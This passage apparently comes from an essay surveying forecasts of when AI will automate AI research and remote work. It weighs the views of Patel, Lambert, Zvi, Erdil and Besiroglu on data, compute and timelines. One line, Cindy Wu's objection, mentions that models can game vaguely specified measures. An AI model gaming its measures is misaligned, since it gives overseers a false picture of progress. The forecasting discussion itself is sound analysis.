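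Cindy Wu objected on X that laboratories first have to turn vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel suggested some measures, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also described a study he had funded, with a Princeton student, of pretraining from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. The data improved mainly through better filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in the subject. This supports the coverage account's emphasis on data but weakens the forecast that gaps must close one at a time, since one better filter can improve the data for many subjects.

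Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts much of the evidence but not the conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, but he thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". It would count against his view if AI systems discovered a training method that let models learn new skills from far fewer examples.

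Zvi thought many of the autumn's revisions were overdue. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asked why people had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting. He gave a little under a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027.

Patel's forecast depends on progress becoming much faster. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which took about six years. If AI led nearly all the research at a laboratory by late 2028 and progress there was only two or three times as fast as in 2025, his central claim would be in doubt.

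### Erdil's longer wait

In April 2025 Ege Erdil, then a cofounder of a company that aims to automate all work, told Patel that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does might arrive around 2045. He thought people underestimate how many abilities a job takes. Booking flights, for example, is only a small part of a travel agent's work. Many human skills also have no good training data. And evolution's long head start on perception and movement, which Sutskever also mentioned, can make the things people find easy the hardest to automate. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

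His example of a gap between knowledge and action was Claude playing Pokémon. Claude could probably have given a stuck player decent advice about getting out of Mount Moon, a cave in the game, but it got stuck there itself for 48 hours.

His cofounder Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computation used for the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten factors of ten over the previous decade, and that AI had gained about one major ability for every three factors of ten. Perhaps three or four more were affordable. He named three abilities that might still be missing: staying coherent over long periods, acting independently, and fully combining text with images and sound. At the old rate, gaining all three would take nine more factors of ten, so the affordable growth would be enough for only the first.

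The calculation depends heavily on what counts as one ability. Patel also pointed out that reasoning had needed only a small amount of extra computation once pretrained models existed. Some of Erdil's other evidence is now out of date. He found it remarkable that models with so much knowledge had never made an interesting connection between fields, but they have since made many. It is less clear whether they can invent important new concepts.

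Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, expects full automation sooner than he used to, but his median date is still 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If that date includes physical work, which the 2045 estimate left out, his forecast has moved by more than five years. The main dispute is whether AI can keep improving itself, with fixed computing power and no new real-world data, until it makes a decade of progress in months. Erdil thinks there is a 10–20% chance of this within three years, because he doesn't find the evidence strong enough for a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

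In 2025 Besiroglu said that an AI finishing an unfamiliar game from Steam, the online game shop, would change his mind substantially. Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027, and robots to fold laundry at about human speed, but his median is still 2040, so success at a new game would no longer count against his forecast. An AI that did a whole remote job for months, such as the video editor's job that Patel can't yet hand over, would count against it if it arrived by 2028. A laboratory whose progress sped up many times over while its computing power barely grew would also count against it.
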